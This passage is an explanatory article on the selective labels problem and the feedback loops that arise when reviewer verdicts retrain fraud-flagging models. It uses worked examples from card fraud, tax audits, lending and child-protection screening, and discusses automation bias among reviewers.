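# Selective labels and feedback loops when reviewer decisions retrain the flagging model

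## From flagged case to training example

A flagging model is a statistical model that scores incoming cases by how suspicious they look. The score determines which cases a person checks and which the organisation blocks or refuses outright. Banks use such models on card payments, tax authorities on returns, insurers on claims, and online platforms on posts and accounts. Reviewers record a decision on each case they check, and many organisations retrain the model on those decisions.

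An organisation that retrains its flagging model on reviewer decisions often learns the true outcome only for cases that someone chose to check or accept. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the model's scores determined which cases were selected, its mistakes also affect the next model's training data, which creates a feedback loop. Both problems are hard to see without following a single case through the system. Card fraud is a good example because companies that screen payments have described their methods in some detail.

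### A payment's route through the system

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. When a customer pays online, the card issuer's computers check within milliseconds that the card is active and there is enough money. They also apply a few simple rules written by investigators, which might deny any internet payment on an unsecured website. The issuer authorises every payment that passes, and only then does the flagging model check it for fraud. Much of the benefit of catching a fraud therefore comes from blocking the card before the thief uses it again.

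The model works on *features*, facts about a case in a form that a computer can use. Some come straight from the payment, such as the amount, the time and the merchant. Others compare the payment with the cardholder's history, such as average weekly spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. A €300 train ticket is not unusual in itself, but it is on a card that has only ever bought groceries. The *label* is the recorded answer for a case, here "fraudulent" or "genuine". In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reproduce the labels of past payments from their features as closely as possible. A new payment has no label yet, so the model uses its features to calculate a *score*, commonly a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of fraud.

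The organisation chooses a *threshold*, the score above which it treats a case as suspicious. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.51 and 0.99. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the second does if it is 0.95. An organisation can instead review a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases. In the model used by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the *k* riskiest payments become alerts each day, where *k* is the most that the investigators can check.

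In practice the two methods are much the same. Alerts have to go out while payments are still arriving, and a bank cannot rank a day's payments before the day ends, so it can pick a threshold that yields about as many alerts as its staff can handle. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of fraud in instant payments, sets the threshold so that the alerts would keep five analysts busy. Whether a payment is labelled suspicious can therefore depend as much on the size of the team as on any judgement about risk.

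An investigator then opens the alert, sees the payment details and the score, calls the cardholder, and records "genuine" or "fraudulent". If the payment was fraudulent, the investigator blocks the card and typically also checks its other recent payments, so one alert can produce several labels. At the end of the day, the issuer retrains the model on the labels it now has, and the new version scores the next day's payments.

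The reviewer can be an employee, the cardholder or an AI agent. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, some recent systems send payments with very high scores straight to the cardholder, for example by text message, and use the reply. In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on large language models as investigators that plan the enquiry, query the transaction records and write the report. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent investigates the difficult alerts, and an escalation policy passes some of them to a human. The decision recorded on a reviewed case is a *reviewer verdict* whether a person or an AI agent makes it, and it can go into the training data in the same way.

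### Counting hits and misses

Suppose that a bank handles 100,000 card payments in a day, that 200 of them are fraudulent, and that its staff can review 100. The proportions are invented but not far-fetched. In the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, the earlier of their two datasets averages some 160,000 payments a day, and they assumed that investigators could check 100 cards daily. Suppose also, for now, that every payment comes from a different card and that reviewers never err. At the end of the day the full truth, if anyone could see it, might look like this:

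| | Truly fraudulent | Truly genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 99,740 | 99,900 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The 60 genuine payments that the model flagged are *false positives*. The 160 frauds that it missed are *false negatives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of truly bad cases that the model flagged, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classified correctly, is close to useless when fraud is so rare. This model scores 99.78%, and a model that never flagged anything would score 99.8%.

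Precision and recall trade off against each other. If the bank doubled its staff and lowered the threshold to review 200 payments, the extra hundred would have lower scores and presumably contain fewer frauds. If they contained 20, recall would rise to 30% (60 of the 200 frauds) and precision would fall to 30% (60 of the 200 reviewed payments). The payment company Stripe has published rough figures on this trade-off for card issuers, on a documentation page it now marks as deprecated. Its tools had 10–15% precision and 25–30% recall when tuned to prevent as much fraud as possible, and 25–30% precision and 10–15% recall when tuned to approve as many payments as possible.

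The right balance between false positives and false negatives depends on the harm each causes. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), an account of anti-fraud work by staff of the travel site Booking.com, describes a false positive as either wasting an investigator's time or obstructing a genuine customer, and a false negative as letting a fraud through. False positives add up even when their rate is low. Stripe's *How we built it* gives the rate of online payment fraud as roughly 1 payment in 1,000 and reports that the company's screening wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments blocked by mistake.

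### Where the labels come from

Nobody at the bank ever sees that table whole. The labels arrive piecemeal, from three sources that differ in speed and in reliability.

Reviewer verdicts are the first labels to arrive, often within the day. When an investigator phones a cardholder and learns that she never bought the train ticket, the investigator labels the payment "fraudulent" that afternoon. But verdicts cover only the top row of the table, and those payments are not representative of the bank's business. In the example, 40% of reviewed payments are fraudulent, compared with 0.2% of all payments.

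Outside signals are evidence of the true outcome that arrives whether or not anyone flagged the case. For card payments, the usual signal is a dispute, in which a customer finds a charge she does not recognise on her statement and complains to the bank. Tax and colleagues put the delay for such notices at days to weeks. Cardholders vary widely in how closely they read their statements. The fraud-prevention company Ravelin combines disputes with reviewer verdicts. According to its *How do we build a machine learning model*, a customer gets the label "fraud" after either a fraudulent chargeback (a payment reversed because of a fraud claim) or a fraud verdict from the merchant's own staff.

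Every other payment gets a *default label*, which the system assigns without any check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a set-up in which a payment goes into the training data as "genuine" if nobody has disputed it after a set time, such as a month. This label is correct for most payments but wrong for any fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that cardholders eventually dispute 130 of the 160 missed frauds. The day's payments then have 100 labels from reviewers, 130 from disputes and 99,770 by default. Thirty of the default labels are false. They make up only about 0.03% of the default labels but 15% of the day's fraud, and the next model trains on all thirty as examples of honest payments.

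Automatic blocking leaves a different gap. If the system refuses a payment, no money moves and the cardholder has no charge to dispute. A shop that blocks a good customer may never find out. Tax and colleagues point out that the organisation is left with a mere suspicion, and they argue that such cases should not count as labelled.

Because verdicts and delayed labels differ so much, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on each and averaged the two scores. If they had trained a single model on both, the few recent verdicts would have had little influence compared with the far more numerous labels that arrive a month late.

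### Why reviewers get the riskiest cases

It may seem odd to spend every review on cases the model already suspects. The reasons are mostly economic, and they are good ones.

Businesses can review only a limited number of cases by hand, and the limit varies widely. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), an industry survey, online merchants said they screened 21% of orders by hand, while the imaginary bank can review only one payment in a thousand. But the merchants' share was down from 25% in 2024, and 52% of senior fraud staff expected spending on personnel to stay flat or fall over the next two years. Reviewers' attention is limited too, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start ignoring alerts when too many turn out to be false.

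Fraud is also very rare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, counts about 17 million fraudulent payments in 2024 among 111 billion made with cards issued in the European Economic Area, which is 0.015%, or one in 6,500. For remote payments, mostly online purchases, the rate was 0.068%. An investigator who checked 100 remote payments a day at random would find a fraud about once a fortnight. At the imaginary bank, where fraud is more common, 100 random checks a day would find one fraud every five days, while checking the 100 highest scores finds 40 a day.

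Checking a case is worthwhile when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the case is fraudulent, *v* the loss that a check would prevent and *c* the cost of the check. The average fraudulent card payment in the EBA figures was €76. *PixSim* assumes a median review time of six minutes, a guess for which its documentation cites no public source. At an assumed staff cost of €30 an hour, a check then costs €3 and is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%. Checking a random remote payment would save about five cents on average, far less than the check costs. This estimate is crude, because catching one fraud and blocking the card may prevent several more. But even if a check saved ten times as much, the break-even probability would be 0.4%, still about six times the average fraud rate for remote payments.

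The choice of which cases to review can greatly affect how much abuse a team finds. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports a five-month trial in which investigators reviewed alerts from a new model alongside alerts from older hand-written rules. They confirmed abuse in 71 of 1,925 rule alerts, a precision of 3.7%, and in 23 of 173 model alerts, a precision of 13.3%. If both kinds of alert took equally long to review, an hour spent on the model's alerts yielded more than three times as many confirmed cases of abuse.

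There is a case for using some reviews to improve the model. Tax and colleagues distinguish between investigating the most suspicious cases, which stops the most fraud today, and investigating those that would teach the model most, which may stop more fraud later. Accounts of current practice differ. Shuster and colleagues state in their introduction, without figures, that real alert systems routinely send some randomly chosen payments to review whatever their score. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, writing with an industrial partner, thought this unrealistic because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, and every such check would leave a high-risk payment unexamined. A manager whose 100 daily reviews catch 40 frauds will take that objection seriously.

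The drawback is that outcomes in the bottom row of the table, the unflagged cases, remain mostly unknown. The abuse trial shows what that row can include. Of the 23 cases that investigators confirmed from the model's alerts, 19 were ones that the rules' high-priority queue had missed. However carefully reviewers worked, their verdicts on that queue could not have revealed these cases, because the cases were never in it. Investigators found them only because a second system flagged different cases. That system also leaves cases unflagged, and its developers plan to build updated training data from the new verdicts, which leaves open what a model can learn about the cases nobody reviewed.

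## What the selective labels problem is

*X* stands for the recorded features of a case, such as a payment's amount and merchant. *Y* is the true outcome, which is 1 if the case is bad (a fraud, a false tax return, an unpaid loan) and 0 if it is not. *S* is the selection indicator, which is 1 if an earlier decision about the case revealed its true outcome and 0 otherwise. The problem is that the organisation has *X* and *S* for every case but *Y* only where *S* = 1.

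Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the recorded outcome as a product, which in these symbols is *S* × *Y*. The product is 0 both for a case that someone checked and cleared and for a case that nobody checked. If a database stores the product but not *S*, the two look the same.

### What training estimates

The organisation wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability that a case is bad given its features. A model trained only on labelled cases estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1), the probability that a case is bad given its features and given that someone selected it.

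*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome of interest is whether the authorities place the child outside the home within two years, but the data include this outcome only for investigated reports. A model trained on those reports estimates the chance of placement for children whose cases call workers chose to investigate, whereas the county needs an estimate for every child someone calls about.

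A standard identity of probability shows what is missing:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1) × P(*S* = 1 | *X*) + P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 0) × P(*S* = 0 | *X*)

The records supply every term on the right except P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 0), the share of bad cases among those that nobody selected. Suppose an office checks 20% of the cases with certain features and finds that 30% of the checked cases are bad. These contribute 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 percentage points, to the true rate, which is 6% if none of the unchecked cases are bad and 86% if all of them are. Liu and colleagues prove their results for this situation by letting the missing share take any value from 0 to 1, because the records are compatible with all of them. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how the selection worked.

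The usual assumption is that, among cases with identical recorded features, the selected ones are bad as often as the others. In symbols, P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 0), and both then equal P(*Y* = 1 | *X*). Statisticians call such labels *missing at random*. The name is misleading because the organisation can check one kind of case a hundred times as often as another, provided that, among cases with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to whether a case is bad.

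A further condition, *overlap*, is that every kind of case must have a selection probability, P(*S* = 1 | *X*), above zero. If a kind of case is never selected, P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1) is undefined for it. In practice, the selection probability also has to be well above zero. If an office gives each return of a certain kind a one in 10,000 chance of an audit and receives 8,000 of them, there is a 45% chance that it audits none. Liu and colleagues assume *strict* overlap, which keeps the probability above some fixed minimum, and show that under both conditions the data determine the quantities they study.

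### Three ways of picking tax returns

Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 returns from self-employed people. Of these, 2,000 include large expense claims, and 400 of those (20%) understate the tax due. The other 8,000 include ordinary claims, and 400 of those (5%) understate it. The size of the claim is the only recorded feature, and an audit always shows whether a return understates the tax. What the office can learn depends on how it chooses which returns to audit.

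| How the office chooses | Large claims: false returns found (true rate 20%) | Ordinary claims: false returns found (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery, half of the large claims and 5% of the ordinary ones | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| By a fixed cut-off, all of the large claims and none of the ordinary ones | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | None audited |
| By auditors' judgement, half of the large claims and 5% of the ordinary ones | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

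With the lottery, the office finds 220 false returns in 1,400 audits, or 15.7%, which is nearly double the true rate of 8%. The figure is too high only because large claims make up most of the audits. The rate within each kind of return is correct, so the office can apply the two rates to all 10,000 returns and get the true total of 800 false returns. Real samples would show some chance variation. The method also works without a lottery, as long as the choice of returns is unrelated to who is cheating. For example, auditors could choose returns according to which local branch had a free afternoon, if that had no connection to cheating.

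With the cut-off, the rate of false returns is correct for large claims but could be anything for ordinary claims. A model will still estimate the rate for ordinary claims by extrapolating from the large ones. Suppose that 25% of returns with claims of around €60,000 are false, as are 15% of those with claims of around €40,000. A straight line through these figures gives 5% for claims of around €20,000, which happens to be the true rate in this example. But if 40% of the people with modest claims were hiding cash income, the audits would have given the same results and the model would still predict 5%. Nobody can tell from the audit data whether the extrapolation is correct.

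Fixed cut-offs are common in medicine. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker used to screen for prostate cancer. A biopsy establishes whether a man has the disease, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information about cancer in men below it. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that threshold-based testing decisions leave gaps in training data that include only labelled patients.

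Overlap can also fail when human decision-makers all agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that in New Hampshire a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the data may contain no such defendants who were released. To test extrapolation, they also made a partly artificial version of the hotline data in which the reports that call workers confidently screened out were low-risk. A model trained on the investigated reports did not generalise to these screened-out reports. In the real data, the equivalent model gave such reports fairly low risk scores, which is reassuring if the call workers were right, but the outcomes needed to confirm that are missing.

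When auditors use their judgement, the office audits as many returns of each kind as it does with the lottery, so overlap holds. But suppose the auditors also read letters from former employees and remember which accountants have been careless before, and none of this goes into the database. This *unrecorded information* helps them find 300 of the 400 false returns among the large claims and 80 of the 400 among the ordinary ones. Their success makes the training data worse. A model trained on their audits estimates rates of 30% and 20%, and so predicts 2,200 false returns overall when there are only 800.

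Nothing in the database would reveal the error, because the records would look the same if 30% of large claims and 20% of ordinary ones really were false and the office chose by lottery. Medical researchers draw the same distinction. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that are correct) are unbiased if the test result alone determined which patients had the definitive examination, but they can be wrong if doctors also acted on other information about the patient.

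A flagging model that chooses cases by itself can't use what the auditors know, so selection depends only on recorded information, provided the organisation keeps the features the model used. However, a strict threshold leaves no overlap between audited and unaudited returns. When auditors choose the cases, more kinds of return get checked because different auditors choose differently, but their choices depend partly on information that isn't in the database. Many organisations have both problems, because a model draws up the list and a person decides which cases on it to pursue.

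### Unchecked cases and refused cases

The same formula describes the tax and lending examples, but the labels are missing from opposite ends of the risk scale. Reviewers don't check tax returns that seem low-risk, so they don't find out which of those should have been flagged. Lenders refuse applicants who seem high-risk, so they don't find out which of them would have repaid.

Investigators learn the outcomes of only the cases they open. A welfare office that checks 500 claims and finds 100 overpayments knows that it investigated 400 people who had claimed correctly, but not how many overpayments remain among the claims it never opened. Similarly, content moderators who see only the posts that a model sends them can count the harmless posts in their queue. If the model gives a harmful post a low score, the post stays online and the moderators hear of it only if a user reports it. Reviewing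 only selected cases therefore hides false negatives, the bad cases that the organisation missed.

Lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they accept. If a borrower defaults, the lender knows that accepting her was a mistake. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no loan and so no repayment to record. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, describes the task as learning to decide when one of the two decisions yields no observed outcome. A payment company that blocks purchases has the same difficulty. Suppose it blocks 50 payments, 15 of them from genuine customers. Precision is then 70%, but the company cannot calculate it unless those customers get in touch or it lets some suspicious payments through. In both examples, the missing outcomes hide false positives, the good cases that the organisation turned away.

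In lending, the effect of unrecorded information also tends to reverse. Suppose a loan officer interviews 1,000 applicants with identical recorded features and accepts 600. Of those she accepts, 30 (5%) default. Of the 400 she refuses, 80 (20%) would have defaulted. The true default rate for applicants with these features is 110 in 1,000, or 11%, but a model trained on the accepted loans estimates 5%. The loan officer's skill makes these applicants look safer than they are, whereas the auditors' skill made their type of case look more dangerous. If the lender later replaces her with the model and drops the interviews, it will take on more bad loans than the model predicts.

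A card issuer can lack labels both for payments it blocks and for payments it lets through unreviewed. Cardholders' disputes reveal some of the frauds it missed. A tax office has no equivalent of these disputes, because the person who knows that a return is false is usually the one who filed it.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish decisions that grant an *opportunity*, such as a loan or release on bail, from decisions that provide an *intervention*, such as tutoring for students at risk of failing. In the tax example, an audit does not change whether last year's return was false, but tutoring may well change whether a student fails. Even perfectly recorded results for tutored students therefore do not show what would have happened without tutoring, which someone deciding whom to help needs to know.

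### Rare, late, wrong and outdated labels

Other defects in training data are easy to confuse with selective labels, partly because they often occur together. Suppose that in February thieves begin using stolen card numbers to buy €15 phone top-ups. On 3 March one of them uses the card number of a woman who normally buys groceries with her card. The model gives the payment a low score and nobody reviews it. On 3 April, after a month without a complaint, the system labels the payment "genuine" by default. In mid-April the woman reads her statement and disputes the charge.

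Fraud is rare, so the model would have few examples of it even if the bank knew which payments were fraudulent. More data helps with rarity but does little about selection if the threshold stays the same. A bank with ten times as many payments would get ten times as many reviewer verdicts on high-scoring payments and still none on the top-ups.

The woman's dispute is a *late* label, which the bank could get by waiting six weeks. If she had never looked at her statement, waiting would not have helped. A selective label can stay missing indefinitely because nobody took the step that would have produced it.

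From 3 April until the dispute, the label was wrong. Someone can in principle find and correct a wrong label. A selective label is missing, and it becomes an error when an incorrect default label is recorded in its place. Chang and Wiens describe the same use of default labels in medicine, where researchers training models to predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, often record untested patients as healthy. Labels can also be wrong in ways that more checking can't fix. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of re-arrest, which courts' models commonly use as a stand-in for reoffending. If a court released every defendant and recorded every later arrest, selection would no longer be a problem, but the records would still miss crimes that led to no arrest.

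Finally, the population of payments changed. Before February almost every small top-up was honest, so a low score was correct. P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) then rose for that kind of payment. Selection distorts estimates even if nothing changes, as the tax office's returns showed, and it also makes change harder to notice. The bank can discover the top-up fraud from disputes, but a tax office may get no warning of a new trick in returns it never audits.

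### Where the idea comes from

Several fields discovered the problem independently and gave it different names. In medicine, researchers evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of a definitive examination. That examination is often expensive, painful or risky, so doctors reserve it for patients who already seem ill. Ransohoff and Feinstein called this problem work-up bias in 1978. Begg and Greenes called it verification bias in 1983 and proposed a correction.

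If only patients with a positive result get the definitive examination, the patients whom the test missed do not appear in the data. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that sensitivity, the medical name for recall, then looks too high. It cites a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, the definitive examination.

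Researchers often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that the original authors had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. These reviews are old and provide only weak evidence about current practice, but they show that trained researchers can publish results from selectively verified patients without noticing the problem.

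Economists encountered the problem when studying wages. Surveys record what a woman earns only if she has a job, and women who would earn little may be less likely to work. Average pay among employed women can then overstate what women in general could earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed that this distortion has the same form as the error of leaving a relevant variable out of a statistical model. The omitted variable here is the average effect of unmeasured influences among the people in the sample. Heckman's correction adds this variable to the model when it can be estimated. In credit scoring, the missing people are rejected applicants, and *reject inference* is the attempt to estimate how they would have repaid.

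The current name comes from computer science. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used it for data in which human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases him. They were particularly concerned with unrecorded information that affects both the judge's decision and the outcome, and they proposed a method called contraction for comparing models with human decision-makers despite it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses the name for the general difficulty of evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it is supposed to improve.

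De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels deserve separate treatment from other kinds of sample selection, even when every relevant fact is on record. The older corrections generally assume overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. That may be reasonable when people drop out of a survey for assorted reasons, but a judge or a call worker selects cases by predicting the same outcome the model is trained to predict. The cases they find easiest to dismiss or refuse therefore never receive a label. A flagging model with a fixed threshold does the same thing more consistently, because it never selects a case that scores below the threshold.

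## Verdicts recorded as if they were the truth

Even a case that someone checked can have the wrong label. A payment's "fraudulent" label may come from the cardholder's complaint, an investigator's opinion or an earlier model's score, and a training algorithm treats all three alike.

### Outcome, verdict and label

For the €300 train ticket, the true outcome, *Y*, is whether a thief bought it. If the investigator reaches the cardholder and records her answer, the reviewer verdict, *V*, and the stored label both match it. The three can come apart in several ways:

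| What happens | True outcome | Reviewer verdict | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigator can't reach the cardholder and goes by the high score | Genuine | Fraudulent | Fraudulent |
| The investigator applies a mistaken rule that the whole team follows | Genuine | Fraudulent | Fraudulent |
| The system blocks the payment automatically | Genuine | None | Fraudulent |
| Nobody flags or disputes the payment | Fraudulent | None | Genuine |

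When a model trains on verdicts, it estimates how often reviewers condemn a kind of case, which may differ from how often such cases are bad. Among reviewed cases,

P(*V* = 1 | *X*) = *r* × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) + *w* × P(*Y* = 0 | *X*)

where *r* is the share of bad cases that reviewers recognise and *w* the share of good cases that they wrongly condemn. Suppose that 40% of the reviewed payments of some kind are fraudulent, that reviewers recognise 95% of the frauds and that they condemn 5% of the genuine payments. The model then learns a rate of 41%, which is close enough. But suppose that reviewers distrust first purchases abroad, of which only 10% are fraudulent, and condemn 30% of the genuine ones. The model learns a rate of 36.5% for these payments and will send many more of them to the same reviewers.

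A card charge either was or wasn't fraudulent, and the cardholder usually knows which. When content moderators judge whether a comment is "toxic", no later event settles the question. Guerdan and colleagues use the term *proxy label* for a recorded answer that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Their examples include using the cost of a patient's care to represent medical need, and a supervisor's reviews to represent job performance. Decisions can push the proxy and the real quantity in opposite directions. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may improve her health while raising the cost of her care, so a model trained on cost would score her as needier. Guerdan and colleagues object that research on human and machine decisions commonly grades both against such proxies and calls them "ground truth".

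### Reviewers who see the score

Investigators normally see the model's score before they decide. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead reviewers to accept a wrong alert or overlook a problem that the system didn't flag. *Anchoring* is a related tendency to keep the final judgement too close to a number seen early on.

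Psychologists measure this pull with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An investigator who would have put the chance of fraud at 20%, sees a score of 80% and settles on 50% has given the score a weight of 0.5. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates is often sensible, but it causes a problem in retraining. The investigator has partly copied the score, and the bank then uses the verdict as independent evidence of whether the score was right.

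In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI system's estimate in view. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but at a rate of about 7%, experts who had been right on their own changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. A review of earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

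A much larger experiment used a task closer to alert review, in which a system proposes a label and a person corrects it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online participants to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants who rejected a suggestion also had to supply the correct figure, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. Participants corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra work, and the bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI, surveyed beforehand, predicted performance best, and sceptics caught more errors. If the same holds in a fraud team, the software's designers affect the labels whenever they make one verdict quicker to enter than the other.

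Experiments that pay people a small sum for tasks like checking emissions tables probably exaggerate automation bias among professionals, because the participants have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Similar studies of experts that did find the bias had much weaker evidence for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

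Field evidence from the Allegheny County child-protection hotline is fairly encouraging. In August 2016 the county began showing call workers a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would need placement outside the home was high enough, the screen marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. A software fault then fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

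The workers paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that a correct score would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, although the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they did not follow the score blindly. They investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, and 57% of those the fault had wrongly marked. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

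This was a study of past records rather than an experiment, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Workers were also better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they clearly discounted only at the top of the scale. The measures used to check the workers' decisions are also imperfect, because the corrected score is another prediction and opening a case is another official's decision. The study is therefore good evidence that the workers noticed what the faulty score had missed, but weaker evidence that they were right about the children.

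De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they had heard the call, could look up the county's records themselves, and had learned the job before there was a score. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. An investigator who sees only the score and the fields used to calculate it has much less information.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

A bank might try to find wrong verdicts by asking a second investigator to review a sample. This catches slips, but not mistakes that both investigators make. Suppose the team's guidance is to treat a purchase as fraudulent if the delivery address is not the cardholder's and she does not answer the phone. Some of these purchases are gifts from the cardholder, and two investigators who follow the guidance will both wrongly call them fraudulent.

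The same can happen without a written rule if everyone sees the same score. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers may overstate the quality of their labels when one suggestion has influenced all of them. They also cite earlier research in which people correcting a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors than people labelling unaided, whose errors were more random. With enough examples, a model can average out random errors, but it learns systematic ones as if they were real patterns. Methods that use expert agreement in place of missing outcomes run the same risk.

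### Rejections stored as fraud

Sometimes there is no verdict, and the model's own decision becomes the label. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) write in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that it is common to record refused bank account applications as confirmed fraud, although their true outcome stays unknown, and to train the next model on them. They give no figures for how common this is, but most of them worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

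They tested the practice on real data from a large retail bank, which had received over 500,000 online applications in eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants, a *false-positive rate* of 5%. They explain that banks usually require such a limit because wrongly flagged applicants may take their business elsewhere.

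The first model had correct labels. The researchers trained it on three months of applications, set its threshold on the fourth month (the *validation* data) and tested it on the fifth. They then moved forward a month at a time until they had trained and tested four models. For the later models, they labelled an application as fraud if an earlier model had flagged it, or had let it through and it turned out to be fraudulent. Every honest application that an earlier model had flagged was therefore labelled as fraud.

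The false-positive rate still appeared to be about 5% on the validation data, but measured against the real labels, it rose from 8% to 30% for older applicants. For young applicants, the paper gives 15% for both the first and last rounds. This must be a misprint, because the same sentence describes a threefold increase. A starting rate of about 5% would fit, but that is a guess.

Suppose 10,000 people apply in a month, of whom 9,900 are honest and 100 are fraudsters. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the first model rejects 495 honest people. If it also catches 80 fraudsters and the other 20 come to light later, the database contains 595 "frauds", of whom 495 (83%) are honest.

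The bank trains a second model on these labels and uses the same month's records to set its threshold. If this model rejects the same 495 people, the records show all of those rejections as correct. The bank then sets the threshold so that the model also rejects 5% of the 9,405 people still labelled "genuine", which is another 470. The false-positive rate appears to be 5%, but the model now rejects 965 honest people, or nearly 10%. If every later model repeated all the earlier mistakes in this way, the fourth would reject 18.5% of honest people. A real model would not repeat every mistake, but applicants also change from month to month, and in the experiment the rate for older applicants rose faster than in this simplified example.

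Pombal and colleagues also tried two common remedies. They first set separate thresholds for the two age groups so that both had the same false-positive rate on the validation data, but the real rates still tended to diverge as wrong labels accumulated. They also tried discarding older training data, which seemed to bring the apparent rate closer to the real one but widened the gap between the groups.

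Their set-up is extreme in that no reviewer ever clears an applicant whom the model has flagged. A bank whose staff investigated rejections and corrected the mistakes would accumulate fewer false labels. The set-up also assumes, optimistically, that the bank eventually discovers every fraud it let through.

### A risk engine's past decisions

The opposite mistake is to treat everyone whom the system left alone as honest. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, provide an unusually clear example, because they simulated the company in question and therefore know who was cheating. *Argo-Bench* tests AI agents on the records of an imaginary food-delivery platform in New York. In one task, the agent has to find couriers who steal orders. The platform already has a "risk engine", an automated system that warns suspicious couriers and deactivates some of them. Its record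 for the couriers it warned in the first half of the year was as follows:

| | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Never deactivated | 254 | 202 | 456 |
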